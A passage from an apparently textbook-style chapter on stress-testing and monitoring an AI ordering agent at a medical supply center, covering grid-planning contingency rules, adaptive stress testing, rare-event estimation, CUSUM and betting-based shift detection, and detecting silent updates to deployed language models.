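The next step is to trace each source back and mark what the safeguards share. Bansal and colleagues do this for a driverless car using a diagram with arrows from each function to the functions that depend on it. They treat two functions as independent if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other, so detecting lanes and detecting obstacles count as independent even when both use the same sensor data. A center that copied the method should include sensors, databases and passwords in the diagram, because any of them can cause several safeguards to fail together.

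The diagram should include the fallback too. In the double-entry example, the fallback would also have read a stock position of 900 and ordered nothing, so switching to it would not have helped.

The center should then add an independent measurement at the point of harm. Patients go without the drug when the shelf is empty, so the most useful measurement is a count of usable units on the shelf. Staff should count without seeing the record, or they may just confirm its figure. They should enter the result in a system the agent cannot change. With 400 units counted and 400 on order, the gate calculates a position of 800 and rejects any order below 100. The fallback uses the same count and orders 100.

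Following Xia's first rule, the gate should use the count directly in its limits. If it only compared the count with the record and tolerated a difference of 5%, it could miss a shortage of 25 units when the record shows 500. The count also has errors, and if it can be wrong by 10 units either way, the gate should keep the calculated position between 910 and 1,190. The count doesn't check the order log, so the center still needs the supplier's list to catch canceled deliveries.

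Finally, the center should test the gate with deliberately wrong records. Testers can copy records from past days and add errors such as a delivery entered twice, a canceled order still marked as open, or a storage limit of 1,500 instead of 1,200. They keep the correct records hidden and use them to decide which approvals were unsafe. Some tests should make both the record and the count wrong, for example by leaving expired units on the shelf so that staff count them as usable stock.

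The center should report each kind of error separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Xia's full gate approved no unsafe requests when the records misreported a switch, but it approved 12% when they listed the wrong phase. If a gate approved none of 300 independent unsafe cases of one kind, the 3/n rule would put its unsafe-approval rate for that kind below 1%. Testers should also run the gate on correct records and count how many safe orders it rejects, since a gate that rejected everything would pass all the other tests.

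## Stress testing under rare and severe conditions

The center's tests with deliberately wrong records are one kind of *stress test*, a trial under rare, severe or adverse conditions. An ordinary simulation draws each condition as often as it occurs in practice, so nearly all of its runs are uneventful. Stress testers look for trouble instead, in five steps:

1. Choose the loss. For the medical center, this is a day on which the shelf closes below its 150-unit reserve or, much worse, runs empty.
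2. Choose which conditions may vary, and how far. Demand may surge, and deliveries may come late or not at all.
3. Search for combinations that cause the loss.
4. Estimate how likely those combinations are.
5. Fix the weakness and repeat the test, since a repair can expose or create another weakness.

### Losing one element, then another

Grid planners already work this way. In North America, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, a standard in effect since July 2023 from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids, requires planners to simulate the loss of a single generator, line, transformer or similar device. Engineers call this the *N-1* rule because a grid with N elements has to work with N − 1. After the loss, the grid must stay stable, equipment within its ratings, and voltages within their limits. With narrow exceptions, only customers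 whose own connection failed may lose power.

In an *N-1-1* study, planners remove one element, let operators adjust the grid (for example, by changing generators' output), and then remove a second. The plan may cut off some other customers if the first loss was a line or a transformer, but generally not if it was a generator. A grid with 10,000 elements has about 50 million pairs, so planners may concentrate on the losses they expect to be most severe, but they must record their reasons.

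Losing two lines on the same tower counts as a single event, because one fault can take out both. NERC also lists extreme events, such as a second failure before operators have adjusted the grid, a wildfire, or the loss of a gas pipeline that supplies several power stations. Planners must study the worst of these extreme events and, if failures could cascade, consider ways to make them less likely or less damaging, but they don't have to make the grid withstand them.

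The center can write a similar list. Under the fallback rule, it ends an average day with 300 units in stock. If one delivery of 100 units never arrives, it ends each day with 200 until a replacement comes, which is still above the reserve. If a second delivery of 100 fails before then, stock falls to 100, which is below the reserve, but every hospital is still supplied. If six-day demand also reached 750 units, the most the center's limits allow for, the center would be 50 units short.

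Each simulation needs a defined severity of weather as well as a list of equipment failures. Kang's *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (2025) describes a gap in the existing rules for extreme heat and cold. To close it, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* bases the severity on past records. Planners consider at least 40 years of temperature data and choose one hot and one cold event, each from the 20 most extreme of its kind by three-day average temperature. They repeat the study at least every five years. According to FERC, the federal energy regulator, NERC based its own set of events on 43 years of weather data.

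A rule like this prevents planners from choosing a conveniently mild test, but it doesn't guarantee a very severe one. Twenty events in 40 years is an average of one every two years, and the records probably won't include a once-in-a-century cold spell.

### Searching for the most likely failure

An agent that makes hundreds of decisions in a row has too many possible futures to list, so testers have to search for failures automatically. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding any failure is often too easy. In a driving simulator, for example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment.

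*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure by training a second program, the adversary, to break the system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let the adversary control the simulated disturbances, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles. It collects points in three ways:

- At each step, it receives log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of the disturbance x that it chose.
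- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses points in proportion to how far the system was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest. The distance penalty gives near misses a better score than runs that stay far from failure, which helps the adversary improve before it has caused any failure.

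At the center, the adversary would choose each day's demand. A day's demand of x units scores −(x − 100)²/800, leaving out a constant. Suppose the fallback is placing the orders and the adversary wants six-day demand to reach 750 units. A sequence with one day of 250 units and five days of 100 scores −28.1. A sequence of six days at 125 units scores −4.7 and is about 15 billion times as likely. The center should therefore worry more about a busy week than about one extraordinary day.

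Lee and colleagues trained the adversary with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. When it returns to a point in the tree, it either tries something new or repeats the disturbance with the highest value of

average score so far + c × √(log N / n),

where N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times it has tried this disturbance there, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favors disturbances that it has rarely tried.

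The adversary needs no access to the system's internal workings. It sets only the simulator's random seeds, which determine every random draw, so anyone can replay a failure by entering the same seeds. A language model can answer the same prompt differently, which can change the replay. In their typhoon tests, Joo and colleagues reduced this problem by recording each answer and reusing it whenever the same agent received exactly the same prompt on the same demand sequence.

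Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Their search found 18 near-collisions from 100 starting positions with two aircraft, counting cases where the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found 25 near-collisions from 100 starting positions. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction and stayed at the same height, because the system coordinated them only in pairs. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

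The same method can compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side and rewarded the adversary when one failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with the older system. The center could run such a comparison whenever its supplier releases a new version of the language model.

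Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. But thousands of less likely failures may add up to a large risk, and the search may have missed the most likely one. When Lee and colleagues found no near-collision from a starting position, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had failed to find one.

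The choice of search method also affects what testers find. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a neural-network adversary found likelier failures than tree search did, and did so more efficiently. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to produce crashes that no driver could avoid and to rediscover the same kinds of failure. They built knowledge of driving into the search, which then found a wider range of failures. At the center, testers could similarly give no bonus for a stock-out that no orders could have prevented.

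### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Once testers know how the system can fail, they need to know how often it will. The probability that six-day demand exceeds 750 is 0.11%. Testers can calculate this figure from a formula without simulation, so they can use it to check a method before applying that method to an agent, for which no formula exists.

If an event has probability p, the relative error of an estimate from n ordinary simulation runs is about

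√((1 − p) / (n × p)).

For p = 0.11%, a relative error of 10% requires about 91,000 runs. If each run covers ten days and the agent takes ten seconds per order, the runs would take about 105 days on one copy of the agent.

*Importance sampling* makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Testers draw the conditions x from a distribution q under which failures happen often, instead of from the true distribution p. The estimate is

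(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that fail.

The adversary's most likely surge, 125 units a day, suggests a good choice of q. If testers draw each day's demand with a mean of 125 instead of 100, about half the runs exceed 750. A run with total demand S then has a weight of

p(x)/q(x) = exp(−(S − 675)/16).

A run that just reaches 750 counts as 0.0092 of a failure, and a run that reaches 800 counts as 0.0004. About 350 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%, and would take less than ten hours with the same agent. The reduction in runs is even greater for a stock-out, which requires six-day demand above 900 and has a probability of about 5 in 10 billion. Plain simulation would need about 220 billion runs to estimate that probability, while importance sampling with a daily mean of 150 would need about 700.

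These run counts apply to the fallback. An agent would probably need more runs because its stock position varies more. Importance sampling can also give a badly wrong estimate if the agent fails in a way testers did not expect. For example, an agent might order too much after quiet weeks and overfill the store. Runs with a mean demand of 125 would almost never show this failure, so the estimate would be too low, with no sign of error. Testers should therefore search for several kinds of failure first, then draw some runs from conditions close to those that cause each kind.

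*Splitting* divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. When the fallback places the orders, closing stock falls below 250 in 15.4% of runs. It falls below 200 in 13.4% of those runs, and below 150 in 5.3% of the runs that fall below 200. Multiplying the three percentages gives a 0.11% probability that closing stock falls below 150.

To measure the second stage, testers copy the runs that fell below 250 and change some of the demand in each copy while keeping closing stock below 250. They then count how many of the new runs fall below 200, and repeat the process for 150. If the simulator can save its state, they can instead restart each copy from the moment it crossed the threshold. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 9,000 runs here, or more because the copies resemble one another. This method is slower than importance sampling, but testers only need a measure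 of how close each run came to failing and don't have to choose a distribution q.

Some simulators are so slow that running them even a few hundred times is impractical. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a fast statistical model that predicts which conditions cause failures. They use its predictions to choose the next simulation runs, and update the model after each round. The accuracy of the estimated failure probability depends on how well the fast model matches the simulator.

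### When the assumptions fail together

All these methods would report that the fallback closes below its reserve on 0.11% of days, because they all take independent daily demand as given. More runs would only make the same figure more precise. If an epidemic or a cold spell gives every pair of days a correlation of 0.3, the variance of six-day demand becomes

6 × 20² + 30 × 0.3 × 20² = 6,000,

and the standard deviation rises from 49 to 77. The table shows the effect on the fallback, both alone and together with a supplier that takes six days to deliver instead of five.

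| Conditions | Days that close below the reserve | Days on which the drug runs out |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.11% | 5 in 10 billion |
| Correlation of 0.3 between days | 2.6% | 5 in 100,000 |
| Delivery takes six days | 17% | 8 in 100,000 |
| Both | 29% | 1.2% |

The correlation makes a stock-out more than 100,000 times as likely, raising its frequency from one day in six million years to one day in about 50 years. The rarer an event is, the more its estimated probability depends on assumptions that can't be tested with data from ordinary days. Even without correlation, there is little reason to trust the figure of 5 in 10 billion, because nobody has enough data to know that demand follows a normal curve six standard deviations from its mean.

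Testers should combine stresses, as the last row shows. Correlated demand and late delivery each cause stock-outs on fewer than one day in 10,000 when they occur alone, but on about one day in 84 when they occur together. They could easily occur together, because an epidemic that fills the hospitals may also keep the supplier's drivers at home.

### Planning for the worst nearby distribution

The center does not know whether the correlation is 0.3 or something else. *Distributionally robust optimization* looks for the decision that performs best under the least favorable distribution near the estimated one. Dai and colleagues write it as

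min over θ of max over P in 𝒫(P₀) of E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P.

This adds an adversary to the average-cost problem. The designer chooses the policy θ. The adversary then chooses the distribution P that makes the policy most costly, from a set 𝒫(P₀) of distributions near the estimate P₀. Grid planners do something similar with a list of equipment failures instead of a set of distributions.

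Designers often measure how close two distributions are with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that the outcomes of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. For example, if demand rises by 100 units in the worst 1% of cases and stays the same in the rest, the new distribution is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit away from the old one.

They also need a measure of how bad the worst cases are. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at the 99% level is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. If the center's demand is independent from day to day, its six-day total exceeds 714 units in 1% of cases and averages 731 in those cases, so the CVaR is 731. Unlike the threshold of 714, the CVaR rises if the worst cases become more severe.

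Suppose the center wants its closing stock to average at least 150 in the worst 1% of cases. It needs a stock position of 731 + 150 = 881, which the fallback's target of 900 satisfies. If an adversary can choose any distribution of six-day demand within a Wasserstein distance r of the original, its best strategy is to put the whole change on the worst 1% of cases, adding 100 × r units of demand to each.

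| Allowed distance r | Average demand in the worst 1% of cases | Stock position needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 731 | 881 |
| 1 | 831 | 981 |
| 2 | 931 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1,031 | 1,181 |
| 4 | 1,131 | 1,281, which exceeds the storage limit |

The answer depends on r, which no calculation can determine. Distance is also a poor measure of how plausible a distribution is. A correlation of 0.3 moves the distribution of six-day demand by about 23 units but raises the CVaR only from 731 to 806. Setting r at 23 would include this case, but it would also allow the adversary to add 2,300 units to demand in the worst 1% of cases. The center would do better to vary the correlation directly.

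Dai and colleagues recommend that designers first define the limits that must always hold and the loss they want to avoid, then decide which kinds of change are plausible. They should then choose a measure that suits those changes, set its size from past periods of stress, and weigh the extra protection against its cost. They should report the ordinary and worst-case results side by side so managers and regulators can see how cautious the plan is.

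### Generating whole scenarios

Larger operations need scenarios in which demand, delays and breakdowns remain consistent with one another over weeks. Language models can help write these scenarios, but Zheng and colleagues propose checking the results with separate tools, which could reject a scenario in which a delivery arrives before it is ordered. Other generative models can learn to produce scenarios from past data.

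Dai and colleagues favor flow models for stress testing, and also propose them for generating decisions. A flow model follows a fixed path from each starting point, so the same starting point always leads to the same scenario. A *diffusion model*, by contrast, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, usually adding new randomness at each one. With a flow model, an auditor can trace a scenario to its starting point, replay it exactly and calculate how unusual it is. Designers can also adjust the path to turn ordinary scenarios into the worst ones in the allowed set, instead of using a fixed list of hand-written tests.

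Dai and colleagues acknowledge that determinism guarantees neither safety nor certification, and that it can spread an error faster if the limits built into the model are wrong. They also note that diffusion models have a deterministic version. Testers can usually make an ordinary diffusion model repeatable too, by saving the random seed and the exact software version, so the advantage for auditing seems real but modest. The content of the training data matters more, because either kind of generator will tend to produce uneventful weeks if it was trained only on uneventful years.

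### What the simulator leaves out

A search can find only the failures that its simulator can produce. The wheeled robot described earlier stayed within its limit in simulation but violated it in reality under the same check. A simulator can also exaggerate a danger. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby aircraft, so it made sudden maneuvers toward another aircraft look more likely than they are.

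Joo and colleagues chose the severity of their test more carefully than most. They based their simulated port on records of 240 typhoons and 136 ports. When a storm came within 400 kilometers of a port, it disrupted traffic 46% of the time, so they set the chance of closure at 50%. The median disruption reduced traffic by the equivalent of 1.8 normal days, and they tested a three-day closure, close to the 90th percentile. But their port handles only one supply chain's goods, and their factory has unlimited capacity. They warn that real supply chains may behave very differently.

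To check whether their results depended on such choices, they repeated the tests of the simple ordering rule in eight other settings, including a slower recovery, a shorter closure and more accurate forecasts. In every setting, the best response to the warning was for the importer alone to stock up by a quarter or half of the expected shortage. A finding that holds under such changes deserves more confidence, although all the versions may still share an error.

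The center can check its simulator by feeding in the demand and deliveries from the worst weeks on record and comparing the simulated stock with the real stock. Testers can ask warehouse staff whether each failure the search found could really happen. They should also ask about past emergencies that the simulator could not have produced, such as a power cut that spoiled refrigerated stock, and add the missing conditions before the next round of tests.

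### The price of preparing for the worst

Protection against rare events costs money every day. If the center accepts a correlation of 0.3, it has to raise the fallback's target from 900 to about 987 to bring the share of days that close below the reserve back to 0.11%. Average closing stock then rises 29%, from 300 to 387, and more of the drug may expire. Repeating the stress test with the new target shows that stock still closes below the reserve on about 6% of days if deliveries also take six days.

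The center may be paying for extra stock because it assumed the wrong correlation. With the old target, stock ends the day below the reserve on 0.6% of days if the correlation is 0.1 and on about 5% if it is 0.5. A few years of records with one epidemic are not enough to determine which value is right.

Overreacting to a danger can cost more than the danger itself. Joo and colleagues found that, across 1,000 demand sequences, a 50% chance of a port closure added 58 to the expected cost of a supply chain run by the simple rule. The table shows how different responses to the typhoon warnings changed that cost.

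| Extra stock, as a multiple of the expected shortage | Only the importer stocks up | All four companies stock up |
|---|---|---|
| Half | −6 | not reported |
| Equal | +1 | +63 |
| Four times | +111 | +788 |

Holding reserves of four times the expected shortage at every company cost almost 14 times as much as the typhoon threat. These figures include only the costs of storage and late deliveries, so much larger reserves may be worth the expense where a shortage could kill people, as at the center.

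NERC limits the expense by requiring less protection against rarer events. A grid must withstand one failure with almost no loss of supply and may cut off some customers after certain second failures, while planners need only study the most extreme events. The center could set similar levels. At average demand, the reserve should remain intact after one lost delivery, and every hospital should still be supplied after two. For an epidemic that coincides with late deliveries, the center could accept that the drug may run out and agree on a rationing plan with the hospitals in advance.

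## Detecting when conditions have changed

Stress tests cover changes that planners anticipated, but somebody still has to notice when real conditions change. Suppose a hospital opens a new ward and average demand at the center rises from 100 to 120 units a day. Six-day demand then averages 720 units, and the chance that it exceeds 750 rises from 0.11% to about 27%. The gate keeps approving orders that bring the stock position to 900, because its limits still allow for only 750 units of demand.

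### What to watch

The center can watch five kinds of signal.

| Signal | Example at the center | When the center has it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Daily demand, delivery times | The same day |
| The agent's decisions | Order size, and how far it differs from the fallback's order | The same day |
| Slack to each hard limit | Closing stock minus the 150-unit reserve | The same day |
| Gate rejections and repairs | Share of orders that the gate changes | The same day |
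| Outcomes | Patients who went without the drug, units that expired | Days or months later, or never |

*Slack* is the distance between a quantity and its limit. Under the fallback rule, the stock position after ordering is 900 whether hospitals take 100 units a day or 120, so the slack to the gate's reserve limit stays at zero and can't be used to detect the change in demand. But the higher demand lowers average closing stock from 300 to 180, which cuts the slack above the reserve from 150 units to 30. The center should therefore measure slack in closing stock as well as in the gate's calculation.

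The gate already logs the size of each correction. Dai and colleagues recommend also counting how often each limit restricts a decision and treating repeated repairs as a warning.

### Changes in the world, changes in the agent and harmless changes

Larger orders may mean that hospitals need more of the drug or that the agent has started to behave differently. The center can tell these apart by rerunning the agent on recorded inputs from past mornings. If the agent gives the same answers as before, conditions outside it have probably changed. If its answers differ, the cause may be a new model version, an edited prompt or a tool that works differently.

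Changes in tools are easy to overlook. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests for eight kinds of change, including new web addresses, login methods and data formats, and collects 107 real examples from public software registries and changelogs. If the supplier's website began counting open orders in boxes of ten, the agent would misread them even though its model, its prompt and hospital demand had not changed. A replay that used stored responses from the old website would miss this fault.

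Many shifts do no harm. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of an input that is pure noise: its distribution can change without making the model any worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful if

average loss since monitoring began > R₀ + ε,

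where R₀ is the loss under normal conditions and ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. At the center, the loss could be the share of days that close below the reserve, so R₀ is 0.11%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a lasting rise in average demand to 105 would be harmless, because 0.7% of days would close below the reserve. A rise to 110 would be harmful, at 3.3%.

### Control charts and the cumulative-sum test

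A *control chart* compares each new value with fixed limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the mean. At the center, it would raise an alarm on any day when demand was below 40 or above 160. It detects large jumps quickly but modest rises slowly, because if mean demand rose to 120, most days would still fall within the limits.

The *cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test* adds up small deviations instead. Let D(t) be demand on day t. The center keeps two sums:

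S⁺(t) = max(0, S⁺(t−1) + D(t) − 100 − 10),

S⁻(t) = max(0, S⁻(t−1) + 100 − D(t) − 10).

It raises an alarm when either sum exceeds the threshold, here 100. The 10 is an *allowance*, which stops ordinary variation from building up. In normal conditions, each sum tends to fall back to zero. If mean demand rises to 120, the upper sum grows by an average of 10 a day and reaches 100 in about ten days.

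The allowance should be half the shift that the operator most wants to detect. According to the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), this choice detects a shift of that size faster than any other allowance with the same rate of false alarms.

The table applies figures published by JMP, a statistical software company, to the center.

| Mean demand | Average days to an alarm, control chart | Average days to an alarm, CUSUM |
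|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change) | 370 | 465 |
| 105 | 281 | 139 |
| 110 | 155 | 38 |
| 115 | 82 | 17 |
| 120 | 44 | 10.4 |

The CUSUM detects the rise to 120 about four times as fast as the control chart, with fewer false alarms. The 465-day figure is for both sums together, so a center that watched only for rises would have a false alarm about every 930 days.

Harm can still occur within ten days. As the higher demand fills more of each six-day period, the chance of closing below the reserve rises from 0.4% on the first day to 27% from the sixth day on. Over the first ten days, the center should expect to close below the reserve on 1.6 days, compared with 0.01 if demand had not changed. Any extra stock it orders after the alarm takes another five days to arrive.

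The test can start with its sums at half the threshold, which helps if staff have just restarted it after an alarm and the problem may not be fixed. SigmaXL, another software company, calculates that this shortens the average delay from 10.4 to 6.4 days, but also shortens the interval between false alarms from 465 to 430 days.

These figures assume that each day's demand is independent of other days' and follows a normal curve with a known mean and standard deviation. If busy days tend to follow one another, the sums build up by chance and false alarms become more frequent. A correlation of 0.3 between one day and the next would make them several times as frequent. The international standard for CUSUM charts, summarized in iTeh's *Control charts*, treats such dependence as a special case. The center should at least subtract the usual demand for each day of the week, so that quiet weekends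 do not look like a shift.

### Tests that stay valid however long they run

A CUSUM will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Betting tests can keep the probability of *ever* giving one below a chosen level α. They measure evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that conditions have changed.

The gambler starts with one dollar. Each day, the wealth M changes by

M(t) = M(t−1) × exp((D(t) − 110)/20).

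A day with demand of 130 multiplies the wealth by 2.7, and a day with demand of 90 multiplies it by 0.37. If mean demand is still 100, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. By *Ville's inequality*, wealth that starts at $1 and is staked only on fair or unfavorable bets has at most a probability α of ever reaching $1/α. If mean demand stays at 100, an alarm set at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off, even if the test runs for decades.

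The CUSUM is a version of the same bet. The logarithm of the wealth, multiplied by 20, changes by D(t) − 110 each day, just as the upper sum does. The CUSUM also returns to zero whenever it would become negative, as if the gambler could start again with one dollar whenever their wealth would fall below that. Because the gambler can restart without limit, a false alarm is certain in the long run.

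A gambler who gets no fresh money has the opposite problem. In normal conditions, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.5 a day, and after the rise to 120 it grows at the same rate. If demand rises after 1,000 ordinary days, the gambler needs about 1,000 more just to recover the losses. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solve this by dividing the first dollar among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting each day. The gambler who starts on day s receives

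ln 2 × [1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)].

These shares add up to one dollar, so the guarantee still holds. The gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing and only needs to make up for starting with a small share. With the center's bet, a shift after 1,000 ordinary days would take about 31 days to detect at the 1% level, and a shift after ten years would take about 35. Liu and colleagues prove that for any method with this kind of guarantee, the delay must grow somewhat the later the shift occurs.

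### Betting without knowing the distribution

The bet on demand requires a known normal curve. A *conformal martingale* bets on ranks instead. For each new day, the center calculates p, the share of past days with demand no higher than today's. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, apart from errors caused by the limited number of past days. Liu and colleagues use a bet that multiplies the wealth by

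1 + κ[η(p − ½) − |η|ε],

where η is the size and direction of the bet, κ is a constant that keeps the wealth from becoming negative, and ε is a charge that covers errors in the reference data. With n past days, a simple choice is

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the accepted chance that the reference data are misleading. This chance adds to α, so the total risk of a false alarm is slightly less than α + δ.

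With one year of reference data and δ = 5%, ε is 0.071. If mean demand rises to 120, the average rank is 0.76, which is 0.26 above one-half, so the bet gains money. If mean demand rises to 105, the average rank is 0.57. This is 0.070 above one-half, slightly less than ε, so the bet does not gain money. The center would need more past data to detect such a small change with this bet.

The reference data have to stay fixed. Older conformal tests rank each value among everything seen so far, so values from after the shift enter the comparison and make later ones look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) keeps the reference fixed and calculates exactly how likely each rank is, given the earlier ones.

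Liu and colleagues simulated data that shifted by one standard deviation, equivalent to demand rising from 100 to 120 when its standard deviation is 20. An earlier method that uses a fixed reference had a median detection delay of 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. With the later shift, the new method detected 90% of shifts within 72 observations, while the earlier method took 245 to detect the same share. When an image classifier began receiving corrupted pictures after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 pictures with the new method and 245 with the earlier one.

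The same idea works for the gate's log. Suppose the gate normally repairs at most 2% of orders, and the center wants to know if the rate has risen to 10%. It can multiply the wealth by 0.10/0.02 = 5 after each repair and by 0.90/0.98 = 0.918 after each order that needs none. This bet is fair if the true rate is 2% and loses money on average if the rate is lower. The wealth is an example of an *e-process* because the bet is at best fair at every rate that counts as "no change". Four repairs within about 25 days of starting would bring the wealth to $100.

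For a center that receives one observation a day, 30 or 70 days is a long delay to accept in order to avoid false alarms. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) recommends limiting the probability of any false alarm when even one would be unacceptable, and setting a minimum average time between false alarms when occasional ones are tolerable. The center could use a CUSUM to decide when a buyer should review demand, and a betting test to trigger an automatic response that is expensive to reverse.

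### Detecting a change in the agent

*Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change that is not publicly disclosed and materially affects how an AI system behaves for its users. A new safety filter or a new rule for routing requests can have this effect even if the model itself does not change.

Such changes seem to be fairly common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 online model services from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible first pieces of its answer. They then compared the last 24 results with the 24 before them, using

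S = average over all pieces of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|.

The researchers reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. With this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at the company Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. No provider confirmed or explained any of the changes, so the true number is uncertain. The method costs about 14 cents per service per year, but only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return the probabilities it needs.

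Other monitors need only the model's answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests at each check, compares the answers with a baseline, and adds up the evidence with e-values. In tests with known changes, the system detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights at the next check. A small change in the setting that controls randomness took 18 checks to detect. In December 2025, one provider confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a switch to different hardware after a machine failed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduces the number of tokens needed by using prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model changes which answer it gives.

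These tests show that a model has changed but not whether its orders have become worse. For that, the center needs to replay its own cases. *RADE* (2026) measures the drift between two versions as

D = share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes.

The outcomes could be an order within the agent's authority, a request for a buyer's approval, and no order. *RADE* notes that this measure misses changes in content, such as an order that falls from 110 units to 60. *DriftGuard* (2026) checks separately whether the agent chose a different tool, filled in different details, or took the steps in a different order. The center should also replay the old version twice to see how much its decisions vary by chance. If 3% of its decisions differ between the two runs, a 3% difference between versions is not evidence of drift.

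Average scores can hide a regression. *Alteron* (2026) compared successive versions of text classifiers and found that a new version can perform better overall while failing more often on inputs where the decision should stay the same. For example, rewording a delivery notice should not change the order.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where possible, logging it with every decision, and replaying recorded faults after every update. The checking software should judge the replayed answers, since two differently worded answers may be equally safe. *PRISM* (2026) repeats its full test suite every day, which also catches some unannounced changes. Replaying 100 mornings would take the center's agent about 17 minutes, so it could run the replay before each day's order.

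A new model version also makes the monitor's baseline obsolete. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that keeping the old baseline can produce false alarms or, worse, a false sense of coverage. It proposes suspending the agent until staff have validated a new baseline.

### How developers missed faults in their own models

Two incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show that these faults can be hard to detect even with full access. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that user complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that the company did not open an investigation until late August. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

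If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a test of 100 independent requests has a 45% chance of containing no affected requests. Anthropic also found that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid the fault. The company plans to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes that made Claude's coding tools worse in spring 2026. The company reduced the default amount of reasoning on March 4, introduced a bug on March 26 that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write less on April 16. Engineers had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem, but when they later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop in performance. Each change affected different users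 at different times, so together they looked like random variation. An operator should therefore log the date of every change and compare results before and after it.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

Within six days, the center sees how an order affected its stock, but it may never learn that a patient missed a dose. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring in medicine, finds that outcome data often arrive late or are costly or impractical to obtain, and that most research detects shifts without measuring how they affect performance.

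One remedy is to calculate the expected harm from current inputs. If demand has averaged 120 over the last ten days, the center can enter this in its stock model and get 27% without waiting for a shortage. The estimate is rough because a ten-day average has a standard error of about six units.

Another is to check a sample. An operator can estimate the average loss as

average predicted loss for all cases + average (actual − predicted) loss for the checked cases.

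Suppose a program predicts that 2% of all deliveries contain spoiled units. Staff open a random sample, for which the program predicted 3%, and find 5%. The corrected estimate for all deliveries is 2% + (5% − 3%) = 4%. This method uses the sample to correct the program's bias while still using its predictions for the deliveries that nobody opened.

When no outcomes are available, the center can compare the agent's order with the fallback's every morning and investigate if the gap widens. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that also needs no outcomes, with proofs that it flags damaging shifts and tends not to flag harmless ones. Such proofs depend on assumptions about the shift that an operator can hardly check without outcomes.

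Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested monitoring without outcomes on four models that score how harmful a prompt is. The monitor compares the distribution of recent scores with a fixed reference, using the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|.

Each of the 800 test streams contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. With a window of 100 scores, the monitor detected the shift an average of 39.7 prompts after it occurred. False alarms occurred in 2% to 10% of streams without a shift, depending on the model. The test was fairly easy because the change was large and abrupt.

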